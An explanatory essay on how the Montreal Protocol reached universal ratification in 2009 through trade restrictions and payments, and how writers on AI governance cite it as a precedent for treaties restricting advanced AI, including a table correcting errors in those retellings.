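# The Montreal Protocol's universal ratification as a precedent for AI treaties

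## What became universal in September 2009?

Governments phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer under two treaties, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (1985) and the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer (1987). On 16 September 2009 Timor-Leste, a small country in South-East Asia, joined both, making every state a party to them. No treaty deposited with the UN Secretary-General had achieved this before. Writers on AI governance now cite the Protocol as a precedent for treaties restricting advanced AI, partly because its membership is universal. But the Protocol took 22 years to reach universal membership, and in 2009 some states had not yet ratified its later amendments.

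### The Convention and the Protocol

The ozone layer is a region of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams, solvents and spray cans, are so stable that they reach it intact. Ultraviolet light then breaks them apart, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone. As a result, more radiation reaches the ground and causes more skin cancers and cataracts.

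*The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* sets no limit on any chemical. Under Article 3, governments undertake "as appropriate" to cooperate in research and in observing the state of the layer. Lawyers call this a framework treaty, which commits states to work together and leaves the hard obligations to later instruments, known as protocols. The Montreal Protocol sets the binding limits. In its original form, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Europeans OK Pact to Limit Ozone-Destroying Chemicals* in December 1988, it required each party to hold its consumption (production plus imports, minus exports) to the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it by 20 per cent, and by a further 30 per cent by 1998. A state must be in the Convention to join the Protocol, but it can be in the Convention alone, as Equatorial Guinea was for 18 years.

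A government signs a treaty to signal that it means to join, but the state becomes a party, bound by the treaty, only once it ratifies, usually after its parliament has agreed. Ratification can come years later. Senegal signed the Protocol the day it opened for signature and ratified in May 1993; Morocco signed in January 1988 and ratified in December 1995. A state that never signed can accede, which has the same legal effect, and a new state formed out of an existing party can take over its membership by succession. "Universal ratification", the UN's usual phrase, covers all of these routes. Only 46 of the 196 parties had ever signed the Protocol, according to *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements* (2009), the official list from the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that services the two treaties.

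Parties can change the Protocol in two ways, which affects what "universal" means. They can tighten the timetable for a chemical already under control through an adjustment, which binds every party without further ratification. Adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment, and only parties that ratify it separately are bound by it. The University of Oregon's *MEA Membership actions by Timor-Leste* (an MEA is a multilateral environmental agreement) lists an adjustment of November 2018 that took effect for Timor-Leste in June 2019 without its signature or ratification.

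### From 25 signatures to 198 parties

Twenty-four states and the European Community signed the Protocol in Montreal on 16 September 1987. Mexico was the first to ratify, in March 1988, and the United States followed in April. To enter into force, the Protocol needed at least eleven ratifications from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986, so ratification by large users mattered far more at this stage than the number of countries. A batch of European ratifications in December 1988 met the requirement. The Protocol took effect on 1 January 1989 with 29 countries and the European Economic Community as parties, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Montreal Protocol*.

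By early March there were 33. The British minister Virginia Bottomley listed them in a written answer in Hansard (1989), the record of the UK Parliament. Nearly all were industrial countries, and the main exceptions were Egypt, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Uganda.

The joining dates in the Secretariat's status list show 65 parties at the end of 1990, 150 at the end of 1995 and 174 at the end of 2000. Most of this growth came in the first half of the 1990s, when 85 parties joined. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later, both after the parties had agreed in London in 1990 to pay poorer members' costs of complying. Some of the growth came from the breakup of the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia in those years, after which their successor states held separate seats, rather than from persuasion.

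The last 22 states joined over almost nine years. Most were very small (Andorra, Nauru, Niue, San Marino) or coming out of war (Afghanistan, Iraq, Sierra Leone, Somalia). The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XX/1* (2008) records 193 parties in November 2008, and the last three, Andorra, San Marino and Timor-Leste, joined between January and September 2009.

Universality came at the end of the process. When Timor-Leste joined, the parties had already phased out 97 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances under control, according to the Ozone Secretariat's press release *Timor-Leste Makes Montreal Protocol First Global Environmental Agreement to Achieve Universal Ratification* (2009). Nearly all the big producers had been parties since the early 1990s. It is hard to see how the last 22 members could have made much difference to the atmosphere, except as places where others made or sold substances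 that parties no longer could. Universal membership did not rule out cheating by members either, as the later discovery of illegal CFC production in a party showed.

In 2009, "every state" meant the UN's 192 member states, the Holy See, the Cook Islands and Niue. The European Community, which is not a state, was also a party, making 196 in all. Taiwan, which is not a UN member, is not among them. Whenever a new state appears, ratification is no longer universal until that state joins. South Sudan's accession brought the total to 197 in 2012, and the State of Palestine's brought it to 198 in 2019, where it stands today.

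### Timor-Leste joins, with two weeks to spare

Timor-Leste could not have been an early member because it regained its independence only in 2002. On a single day, it acceded to the Convention, the Protocol and all four amendments then in force. The prime minister, Xanana Gusmão, announced the accession on the UN's annual ozone day and promised that the country would "implement and comply with the Montreal Protocol like all other States".

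That would be difficult because Timor-Leste had no phase-out plan and no record of reporting its consumption. The treaties would enter into force for it on 16 December 2009, as the other parties noted that November in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXI/24* (2009), or on 15 December according to the Oregon record. The deadline for developing countries to end their use of CFCs was 1 January 2010, about two weeks later.

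The parties urged one another to control exports to Timor-Leste of ozone-depleting substances and equipment that depends on them, which would stop some of these shipments before they left. They encouraged the country to join an informal prior-consent scheme for such shipments. They asked the committee that runs the Multilateral Fund, through which richer parties pay for poorer ones' compliance, to be flexible about Timor-Leste's project proposals, and they asked the agencies that carry out the projects to help the country collect data and draw up national plans. The Implementation Committee, which looks into suspected breaches, was to take the country's difficulties into account.

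The leniency had limits. Flexibility over funding was to be "without prejudice" to a possible review of Timor-Leste's non-compliance, and the parties planned to reconsider the whole arrangement in 2012. Still, the decision is odd for a moment of triumph, because the parties welcomed universal participation in its opening lines and used the rest to prepare for the possibility that their newest member would break the rules almost at once.

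The help did come, and by the end of 2025 the Fund had approved US$1,693,624 for Timor-Leste, according to the Ozone Secretariat's country profile. The profile lists current projects on phasing out hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs, the first generation of CFC substitutes), staffing the national ozone office, and dealing with stocks of old chemicals. The country now has a licensing system for trade in ozone-depleting substances. The index of the Secretariat's *Decisions on non-compliance* lists only Decision XXI/24 under Timor-Leste, so the parties seem never to have found the country in breach. This is reasonably good evidence that it met its obligations, though not proof, since the parties judge compliance largely from the figures that each government reports.

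### How far "first" is true

Officials described the achievement in several ways in 2009, not all of them accurate. The press release's headline correctly calls the Protocol the first global *environmental* agreement with universal ratification. But a list of facts for editors in the same release describes universal participation as "an achievement unprecedented by any treaty", which is wrong because another treaty had reached it three years earlier.

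In August 2006 the International Committee of the Red Cross announced that a treaty had won universal acceptance "for the first time in modern history" (*Geneva Conventions of 1949 achieve universal acceptance*, 2006). The Geneva Conventions, four treaties that protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in war, had reached 194 states after Nauru acceded in June and Montenegro on 2 August. Their depositary, which keeps the original text and receives the ratifications, is the Swiss government, while the ozone treaties' depositary is the UN Secretary-General. Decision XXI/24 therefore calls the ozone treaties the first "deposited with the United Nations Secretary General" to have universal participation. That is the better version to cite as a precedent. The Secretariat's website later used a looser one in *Treaties and Decisions*, calling them the first treaties "in the history of the United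 Nations" to achieve universal participation.

At the same November meeting, the parties also congratulated themselves, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXI/1* (2009), on the ozone treaties having more parties than any other treaties in history. This separate claim is correct, at 196 to 194, but the difference appears to be the European Community and Niue, so it matters little.

When the Red Cross announced that all 194 states had accepted the 1949 Geneva Conventions, it also reminded "all belligerents" of their duty to obey the laws of war, which suggests that acceptance had not brought obedience. Only 166 and 162 states were parties to the two additional protocols of 1977. States were slower to accept these later additions than the core agreements, as they were with the ozone treaties.

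People were already using the ozone treaties as a precedent for other issues on the day the treaties became universal. Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, called Timor-Leste's accession a signal of solidarity for "other pressing multilateral challenges", above all climate change, according to UN News' *Ban hails universal participation with ozone protection pacts*. The Copenhagen climate conference was less than three months away.

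### What the 2009 count left out

By 2009, four amendments had expanded the Protocol that 25 parties signed in 1987, and each needed its own ratifications. The London Amendment of 1990 added more CFCs and other chemicals and created the Multilateral Fund. The Copenhagen Amendment of 1992 added HCFCs and the pesticide methyl bromide. The Montreal Amendment of 1997 required parties to license trade in controlled substances, and the Beijing Amendment of 1999 controlled HCFC production and trade in HCFCs with non-parties. The ratification counts below come from the Ozone Secretariat (2002) and later yearly decisions of the parties.

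| Date | Protocol | London | Copenhagen | Montreal | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 November 2002 | 184 | 164 | 142 | 84 | 41 |
| 15 November 2008 | 193 | 189 | 184 | 167 | 144 |
| 31 October 2009 | 196 | 193 | 190 | 178 | 160 |
| 16 November 2012 | 197 | 197 | 197 | 193 | 183 |
| 1 November 2014 | 197 | 197 | 197 | 197 | 196 |

In the autumn of 2009, 36 parties to the universally ratified Protocol had not accepted its most recent amendment. Angola, Ethiopia and Lesotho had ratified none of the four amendments. China's absence mattered more because it was by then the largest producer of HCFCs. It had joined the London and Copenhagen amendments but neither of the later two. Timor-Leste, which had acceded to all four in one day, had more obligations on paper than China did.

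The gaps closed over the next five years. The London and Copenhagen Amendments were universal by November 2012, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/1* (2012). Two years later, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVI/1* (2014), the parties urged Mauritania, the only state still outside the Beijing Amendment, to ratify it. Mauritania did so on 4 December 2014, and UNEP's *Montreal Protocol celebrates landmark achievement* (2014) announced the result. Strictly speaking, universality has since lapsed for at least one amendment. The UN Treaty Collection's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lists 197 parties to the Copenhagen Amendment, one fewer than the Protocol has, and the State of Palestine is not among them.

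Governments are still joining the Protocol's fifth amendment, which was adopted in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016 to cut the use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Industry had taken up HFCs as replacements for CFCs and HCFCs. They do not deplete ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and the parties agreed to reduce them by 80 to 85 per cent on timetables that run to 2047. The amendment took effect in January 2019. It had 169 parties in November 2025, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025), and 175 in October 2026, with over 92 per cent of the world's people, according to the Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). AllAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported 176 by mid-November 2026. The 22 Protocol parties that had not joined, out of 198, included Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Libya and Sudan. The United States joined after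 a Senate vote in 2022, and as of April 2026 President Trump had not begun a withdrawal, according to *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* (2026).

Ratification of the Kigali Amendment has been quick by the standards of these treaties, even with 22 holdouts after ten years. Ten years after adoption, the Protocol had 161 parties and the Beijing Amendment had 160. Kigali had the advantage that every state was already a party to the Protocol and knew the process. But its restrictions on trade in HFCs with non-parties do not take effect until 2033, according to the UN Treaty Collection, so the states still outside do not yet face them.

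## How did trade restrictions and payments bring every state in?

The 1987 text of the Protocol restricted trade with non-parties and gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. The parties added funding for developing countries only in 1990. By then, 28 developing countries had joined without it, while China and India had stayed out, so trade restrictions and payments probably brought in different states.

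### Article 4: trade with outsiders

The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* gives the original rules. Parties had one year from the Protocol's entry into force to ban imports of controlled substances from non-parties, so this ban began on 1 January 1990 and closed the parties' markets to CFC makers in non-party countries. A ban on exports to non-parties followed on 1 January 1993, but only for developing-country parties. Richer parties could still export to non-parties, but from that date Article 3 stopped them from subtracting those exports when calculating their consumption, so every tonne they exported this way would use up part of their allowance at home.

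The parties closed this gap in London in 1990. The current text, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, required every party to ban exports of the original substances to non-parties from 1 January 1993. Later paragraphs repeat the import and export bans for each group of chemicals the parties added, starting on 1 January 2004 for HCFCs.

Article 4 also gave the parties until 1 January 1992 to list goods that contain the substances, such as refrigerators. Parties that did not object to the list then had to ban imports of those goods from non-parties within a year of its taking effect. This put pressure on countries that made no CFCs but exported goods containing them. For goods made *with* the substances but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent, the parties had only to decide by 1994 whether a ban was feasible, and in 1993 they decided that it was not. Such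 use is harder for an inspector to detect than CFCs in a refrigerator, because a clean circuit board looks much the same whichever solvent the factory used.

Parties must also discourage the export of technology for making and using the chemicals to non-parties, and must not give new subsidies, credits or insurance for exporting production equipment to those states. Equipment for recycling or destroying the chemicals, or for making alternatives, is exempt.

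A non-party is exempt from the trade bans in Article 4 if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the Protocol's limits and with the bans themselves, and if it has supplied the data to show this. In 1987 the exemption covered only imports from such a state, but it now covers exports to it as well. A government could therefore stay outside the Protocol and keep its trade, but only by doing nearly everything that members do, including applying the bans to other non-parties. The current text also treats a party as a non-party for any substance whose controls it has not accepted, which gives states a reason to ratify the amendments.

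### Articles 5 and 10: time and money

The original text of *Article 5* (Ozone Secretariat) let a developing country delay every control by ten years, as long as it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person each year. This left a lot of room for consumption to grow. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) cites a forecast, made at the time, that China and India alone would account for a third of the world's CFC consumption by 2008.

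In the 1987 text, the parties acknowledged that Article 5 countries would need help but did not settle who would pay for it. At the London meeting in June 1990 they set up the Multilateral Fund for an initial three years, and Article 10 of the amended Protocol later made it permanent. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/8*, the Fund meets "all agreed incremental costs" of these countries. The richer parties pay for it according to the scale that sets their UN dues, and the money must be additional to their other aid.

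Incremental cost is the extra cost of complying compared with carrying on as before. If a factory was going to replace its machines anyway, the Fund would owe it the difference in cost between the old kind and the new. The parties' list of such costs includes converting plants or closing them early, patents and royalties, retraining, research, importing substitutes, and collecting and recycling old chemicals. The costs must also be "agreed", so a government cannot simply send in a bill. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the rules call for checking each item for double counting and taking account of any savings from the new process.

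An Executive Committee of fourteen parties, seven from the Article 5 countries and seven from the rest, runs the Fund. It decides by consensus if it can. Otherwise a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority in each group, so neither group can outvote the other. *Financing environmental policies in the South* calls these equal voting powers "an almost revolutionary precedent in North-South relations". At the World Bank, by comparison, votes depend largely on how much a country has paid in. DeSombre reports that at its third meeting the committee rejected every work programme the agencies had proposed, because the programmes were confusing and overlapped.

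The first budget, for 1991 to 1993, was $160 million. Under the contribution scale in the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), the United States was to pay a quarter of this, or $13.3 million a year, Japan $7.1 million, the Soviet Union $6.3 million and Liechtenstein $6,276.

The parties also agreed to add as much as $80 million "when more countries become Parties". They didn't name the countries, but Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, had told the meeting that two of the states still outside represented over a third of mankind, which can only mean China and India. Margaret Thatcher similarly offered at least $9 million from Britain, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

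The budgets that the Multilateral Fund lists for 1991 to 2026 total about $6.22 billion. Governments have probably paid in less, since a budget can include money left over from earlier years. For example, the parties agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million is new and $335 million is carried over, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The total is 28 per cent less than the previous three-year budget. The parties' expert panel had estimated the need at between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, allAfrica reported during the talks. The Secretariat calls the result adequate, but EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates said it fell short of what developing countries need.

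### Why a trade threat can hold everyone in

An example with invented numbers shows how trade restrictions and payments work together. In a world of 200 states, complying costs each state 10, and its own compliance brings it a benefit of 1. Each state also benefits when others comply, but it gets that benefit whether or not it joins, so this doesn't affect its decision. Without trade restrictions, a state that joins loses 9, so none join.

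Now suppose that a state outside the treaty loses 0.2 in trade for each member. At 45 members, the participation threshold, this loss equals the net cost of joining, which is 9. With more members than that, a state does better to join. A side payment of 4 cuts the net cost of joining to 5 and lowers the threshold to 25.

The economist Scott Barrett has used this kind of reasoning to explain why the Protocol's membership held. Once every state has joined, a state that left would save 9 and lose 39.8 (0.2 for each of the other 199), so none leaves. But a world with no members is also stable, because a state that joined alone would lose 9. Such a treaty has to get past the threshold before membership can grow without further pushing. The Protocol's entry-into-force rule helped, since no state had to start cutting until enough of the big users had also joined.

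The threat to restrict trade works only if outsiders believe it. Restrictions normally also hurt the country that imposes them, because its firms lose customers and suppliers, so outsiders might expect members to back down. Barrett argues that members had their own reasons to follow through. If they cut production at home but kept trading freely, production would move to countries outside the treaty (economists call this leakage), and members would lose the industry along with much of the environmental benefit. Import bans protected them against both losses. If the threat brings every state in, members never have to carry it out.

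The simple version leaves out how much real states differed. The table varies the numbers by type of state, but it is still only an illustration.

| State | Cost of complying | Benefit from own compliance | Trade loss per member | Side payment | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small importer | 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 45 |
| Small importer with payment | 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 25 |
| Large producer | 10 | 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 450, so it never joins |
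| Large producer with payment | 10 | 1 | 0.02 | 6 | 150 |
| Rich state that gains from acting alone | 10 | 12 | 0.2 | 0 | None |
| Small importer once substitutes are cheap | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 10 |

### What moved China, India and South Korea

In DeSombre's account, China and India match the large producer in the table. She argues that countries that imported CFCs had an obvious reason to join, because membership guaranteed their supply. China and India could make their own, and they could have formed a separate trading bloc by selling to other non-parties, which would have weakened the threat of trade restrictions for everyone else. She takes their initial refusal to join as a sign that the restrictions alone would not have been enough, and credits the Fund with making universal participation possible.

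The record of the London meeting supports her on India and China, which both attended as non-parties. After the parties had adopted the amendment that created the financial mechanism, India's representative said that the original Protocol had discriminated against developing countries, that the new text met many of their concerns, and that she would recommend it to her government. China's representative said that he would recommend ratification. Both countries had stayed out when the Protocol relied only on extra time and trade restrictions to bring them in, and both joined within two years of the offer of money.

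This still does not separate the effect of money from that of trade restrictions, because the London package also extended the export ban to all parties, and India joined about six months before that ban began. DeSombre's third example, Brazil, does not support her argument. She dates its entry to 1992, after the Fund was created, but the Ozone Secretariat's London report lists Brazil among the parties present in June 1990.

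The contribution scale adopted in London is better evidence that the trade provisions brought states in. It lists 23 developing countries that owed nothing. All of them had joined before the Fund existed, although some may have expected help because the parties were already negotiating it. The scale also lists five developing countries that had joined but did not qualify under Article 5, and were now being asked to pay into the Fund: Bahrain, Malta, Panama, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Singapore, which owed $69,041 a year, did not join for the prospect of a grant. As a trading port, it most likely joined for access to CFCs and export markets, though the list does not record motives.

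South Korea is a standard example of a state that joined because of the trade provisions. It exported refrigerators, cars and electronics to countries that were about to restrict such goods from non-parties. It had not yet joined at the time of the London meeting, where a delegate from one developing country complained that its consumption per person fit neither the rules for rich states nor those for poor ones. The meeting's report does not name the country, but South Korea would fit. South Korea joined in February 1992, as the import ban on goods containing CFCs was approaching. This timing fits the trade explanation, but the evidence is circumstantial.

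Thirteen developing countries joined between the London meeting and the next one a year later, bringing the total to 71, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. It is hard to tell how much the Fund contributed to this increase, because money became available to every Article 5 country at once, just as the trade bans were starting to take effect and membership was growing.

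Statistical studies of ratification face the same difficulty. Kurt Beron, James Murdoch and Wim Vijverberg (2003), and later Ulrich Wagner (2016), built models in which one government's decision to ratify can depend on what others do. This is the right way to look for a participation threshold. But a state may become more likely to join as its trading partners do for reasons other than fear of losing trade. Its partners may be lobbying it, it may be copying them, or they may all be responding to the same news about the ozone hole.

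Comparing countries just above and just below 0.3 kilograms per person would better isolate the effect of the money, because only those below the line could receive it. But in 1990, only five of the developing countries that had joined were above the line. Adding the country that complained at the London meeting of being stuck still leaves too few for a useful comparison.

Membership figures do not show that the payments also gave Article 5 countries a strong incentive to produce more CFCs. These countries faced no actual limit on CFCs, beyond the ceiling per person, until a freeze began in July 1999 at their average level for 1995 to 1997. DeSombre points out that producing more before then raised the level at which the freeze would hold them, and that the Fund would pay for the later conversion. In 1996 China applied for money to convert one plant making halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers,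 while it was building others. The Executive Committee eventually disallowed this kind of funding, and it also ruled out paying to convert or close any plant built after August 1995. Because the limits came so late, joining in 1991 required less of China than it had of Germany or Japan, and the delay may have attracted China as much as the money did.

### Did the rich states need persuading?

A rival explanation for the whole episode is that the states that mattered most at the start would have acted anyway. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that cutting CFCs would be worth dozens of times its cost to the United States even if no other country joined in, mostly because it would prevent deaths from skin cancer. A state in that position is the rich state in the table, with no threshold, and it needs no trade threat or payment to act. The United States had already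 restricted some uses of CFCs before any treaty existed.

American industry also came to support international controls. DeSombre describes how DuPont, the major US manufacturer, and the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, the industry's lobby group, called for them during the negotiations. They expected strict rules at home anyway and did not want foreign competitors to escape them. Companies developing substitutes also stood to gain from a treaty that created customers abroad.

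It is harder to say how much credit the substitutes deserve. DeSombre says it is a mistake to think they were already available in 1987, a common view that would make the treaty look easy. DuPont had stopped its research on substitutes at the beginning of the 1980s and resumed it only in 1986, during negotiations for the Protocol. Two years later, DuPont and AT&T announced competitively priced substitutes for uses such as electronics and food packaging. Many other substitutes sold for five to ten times the price of the CFCs they replaced, and taxes on CFCs helped make them competitive. The United States began taxing CFCs in 1990 at $1.37 a pound, adjusted for how much damage each chemical did, and had raised the rate to $5.35 by 1995.

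Most rich countries then phased out the chemicals faster than the Protocol required. This may mean that the obligations were never very demanding, but DeSombre argues that industry would not have changed course without international regulation. She is persuasive that substitutes were not readily available, but on her own evidence domestic regulation deserves much of the credit. DuPont restarted its research when it expected rules from the US government as well as from the treaty, and there might have been no treaty without American pressure.

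Self-interest therefore best explains why the first large members joined. The United States and the other early industrial parties wrote the trade restrictions, so they were hardly the targets, and they paid into the Fund. The restrictions made it safer for them to act by stopping competitors outside the treaty from taking over the business. Money and extra time seem to have been decisive for China and probably for India. The trade provisions are the most plausible reason that the many smaller importers joined between 1988 and the mid-1990s, and the Fund made the decision easier from 1991.

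Trade restrictions and payments don't explain very well why the last 22 states took so long to join. By the end of 2000 there were 174 parties, so a small importer in the illustration would have been losing almost 35 in trade to avoid a net cost of 9, and should have joined years earlier. Substitutes had also become cheaper, which lowered the threshold further, and poor countries could get grants from the Fund. Most of the remaining states were very small or coming out of war, and their governments probably had little capacity to spare for drafting the papers and getting them signed.

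## What do writers on AI governance claim on the strength of it?

Most writers on AI who cite the Montreal Protocol use it simply as an example of governments jointly restricting a profitable technology, and say little about its trade restrictions or payments. They differ widely in how much they conclude from it, and only some mention that every state joined.

### Proof that governments can do it

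Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, make the boldest use of the Montreal precedent. They propose an international institution with a monopoly on developing the most advanced AI, and a ban on training such systems anywhere else. Members would make cloud-computing companies block training runs above a set amount of computing power. They would also deny AI chips, and the designs and equipment for making them, to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

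In their conclusion, the three describe how scientists found that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer and governments agreed to phase them out. The resulting agreement is "considered the UN's first universally ratified treaty". They also cite the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and a trade agreement that they credit with giving poorer countries access to medicines. They conclude that such examples show that countries facing comparable dangers have cooperated to restrict dangerous technologies. Only the ozone example fits that description, so their conclusion depends almost entirely on it.

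Yet they say in both the abstract and the conclusion that they do not address whether their plan is politically feasible. This is awkward because a precedent is mainly evidence about feasibility. They do sketch a route, in which the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced AI development ban it at home and then build a treaty on those bans. Universal membership would come late, as it did with the Montreal Protocol, though they do not draw the comparison.

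Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a US nonprofit that campaigns on the harms of social media and AI, wanted to break the "spell" of inevitability, the belief that companies and countries will race to build ever more powerful AI whatever anyone does. They argue that this belief fulfils itself, because people who hold it never look for another path. To counter it, they interviewed Susan Solomon, an atmospheric scientist who helped explain the ozone hole, in September 2025 for *The Crisis That United Humanity*, an episode of their podcast, Your Undivided Attention. Solomon had already discussed what ozone could teach about other global catastrophic risks on the Future of Life Institute's *Susan Solomon and Stephen Andersen on Saving the Ozone Layer* (2021).

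One real example is a fair answer to someone who thinks coordination cannot happen. But the Center's newsletter, *From Ozone to AI*, goes further, claiming that "when we see a crisis clearly, we can solve it". Climate change is an obvious difficulty for that claim. Solomon told the hosts that governments have probably cut the warming expected by 2100 from four degrees to three, which is progress but hardly a solution.

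Solomon was also more doubtful than her hosts about the parallel with AI. She gives much of the credit to American consumers, who turned away from spray cans in the 1970s, and is not sure that anything would have happened without them. CFC makers had little reason to keep selling a product that was losing customers, whereas AI companies see a chance to make enormous sums, and she said most people don't understand what AI is. Raskin eventually suggested that China might move first by banning uncontrollable AI at home, which would make it easier for other countries to agree, though he was unsure how believable this was. That scenario is at least closer to how the Protocol began than one in which all countries act together.

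### A smaller claim

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants governments to stop AI development short of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than human experts. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), MIRI researcher Aaron Scher presented a draft treaty that would ban large training runs, restrict AI research and put AI chips under international monitoring. He listed the Protocol as a precedent, along with the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He said that such things "have been done before to some extent", but that this does not make them normal or easy. He wanted the precedents to stop people from dismissing the idea as crazy.

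Scher then went through the differences himself. The CFC market was worth around $10 billion at the time of the Protocol, while the stock of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, was worth $4 trillion. He put the gap between the industries at roughly one and a half orders of magnitude (about thirtyfold) rather than 400-fold, perhaps because the first figure is the size of a market and the second is the value of a company. He also argued that agreement on AI should be easier in one respect, because nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, while a country that built a superintelligence it could not control would be destroyed along with everyone else.

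This modest use of precedent suits what MIRI is asking for. Scher's colleagues concede in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that there is not enough consensus or political will for a halt, and they mainly ask governments to preserve the option of one, which requires only that a halt be possible. The first article of MIRI's full draft, published as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also covers development in non-party states, and its precedents come from arms control: the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and a ban on blinding laser weapons.

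In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) mentions ozone in one sentence, as one of several hard agreements that states have reached. Gan then models whether two leading AI powers could keep up a pause in development, and finds that they could for as long as the monitoring needed to deter secret development costs no more than either of them gains from cooperating. In Gan's example this lasts about 19 months, because growing computing power lets a state that cheats catch up faster. If monitoring cost twice as much, the pause could not start. Gan describes the Protocol as having "nearly every country taking part", which understates its membership today but doesn't affect the argument, because the modelled pause has only two members.

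### Lessons for drafting a treaty

Other writers look to the Protocol for ideas on how to design an AI agreement. One suggestion, borrowed from climate policy, is to put states that stay out at a disadvantage. Its proponents argue that a government can leave the Paris Agreement on climate change without penalty, whereas states outside the Protocol faced trade restrictions. An AI treaty could likewise tie access to members' markets, or rules on legal liability, to membership.

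Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the exit clauses of the Paris Agreement and the ozone treaties are almost identical. Both let a party give notice and leave after an initial period, which is three years for Paris and four for ozone. The United States has used the Paris clause twice, but no state has used the ozone one. The wording of the clauses therefore doesn't explain why the ozone members stayed. Trade restrictions may explain the difference, but so may the much lower cost of giving up CFCs compared with fossil fuels.

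Finke discusses when limits on AI should be relaxed, and sets four tests for a rule on this: accuracy, national sovereignty, verifiability and, last, precedent. Finke recommends letting members withdraw at four months' notice, in case a country outside the agreement starts to catch up with them, but would not recommend a withdrawal clause if every state with a realistic chance of developing frontier AI had joined.

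In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) name three conditions that allowed the Protocol to work: clear scientific consensus on the risk, identifiable alternative technologies, and economic arrangements for who would bear the costs. Solomon and DeSombre both reject the belief that companies already had the alternatives ready, so "identifiable" is accurate. Grey and Segerie suggest that AI governance could copy the Protocol's financial help for developing countries. They also warn that AI moves faster, involves more kinds of actors and has more immediate effects on competition, so it may need new kinds of institution.

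Harris and Raskin also concluded from Solomon's account that countries should begin with a weak agreement and strengthen it over time. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) propose a structure of this kind in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. It would consist of a framework treaty and separate protocols. The safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers of risk, from those that need no international rules to those that nobody may build. A core group of countries could adopt it first, but it "should eventually apply universally", so that no country could develop AI that endangers the rest.

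The Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol follow this design, though Cass-Beggs and colleagues mention neither. Their partial models include nuclear energy, climate change, aviation and finance. They also hope for "rapid universal agreement" on the framework's principles, which the ozone treaties give little reason to expect. The Vienna Convention imposed almost no obligations on its members and still took 24 years to bring in every state, two years longer than the more demanding Protocol.

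Of these writers, only Hausenloy and colleagues and the Center for Humane Technology emphasize universal ratification. Neither argument would change much if a dozen small states had never joined, since nearly every government would still have accepted the restrictions. Scher cites the Protocol for what it did about the chemicals, as do Grey and Segerie. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) does the same, and draws a parallel with pollution from data centres. Cass-Beggs and colleagues eventually need every state to take part, but they don't cite the treaties that achieved this.

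### Errors in the retelling

Several of these accounts get the history wrong, as do some writers outside AI. *Susan Solomon*, a Times Higher Education profile, calls the Protocol the only UN treaty "signed by every single member nation". The Center for Humane Technology's page for *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025) contains a more serious version of this error and repeats part of it in a correction.

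| Source | Claim | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Humane Technology, episode page | All 198 UN member nations came to Montreal in 1987 to sign | 24 states and the European Community signed that day; the UN had 159 members then and has 193 now |
| Center for Humane Technology, correction | The Protocol has 198 signatories, not 190 | It has 198 parties, of which 46 signed |
| Solomon on Your Undivided Attention | The original Protocol only froze production | It also required richer parties to halve their consumption by 1998 |
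| Hausenloy and colleagues | The world moved from CFCs to "safer" HFCs | HFCs spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, which parties agreed in 2016 to cut |
| Finke | The Convention has 198 parties and the Protocol 197 | Both have 198 |

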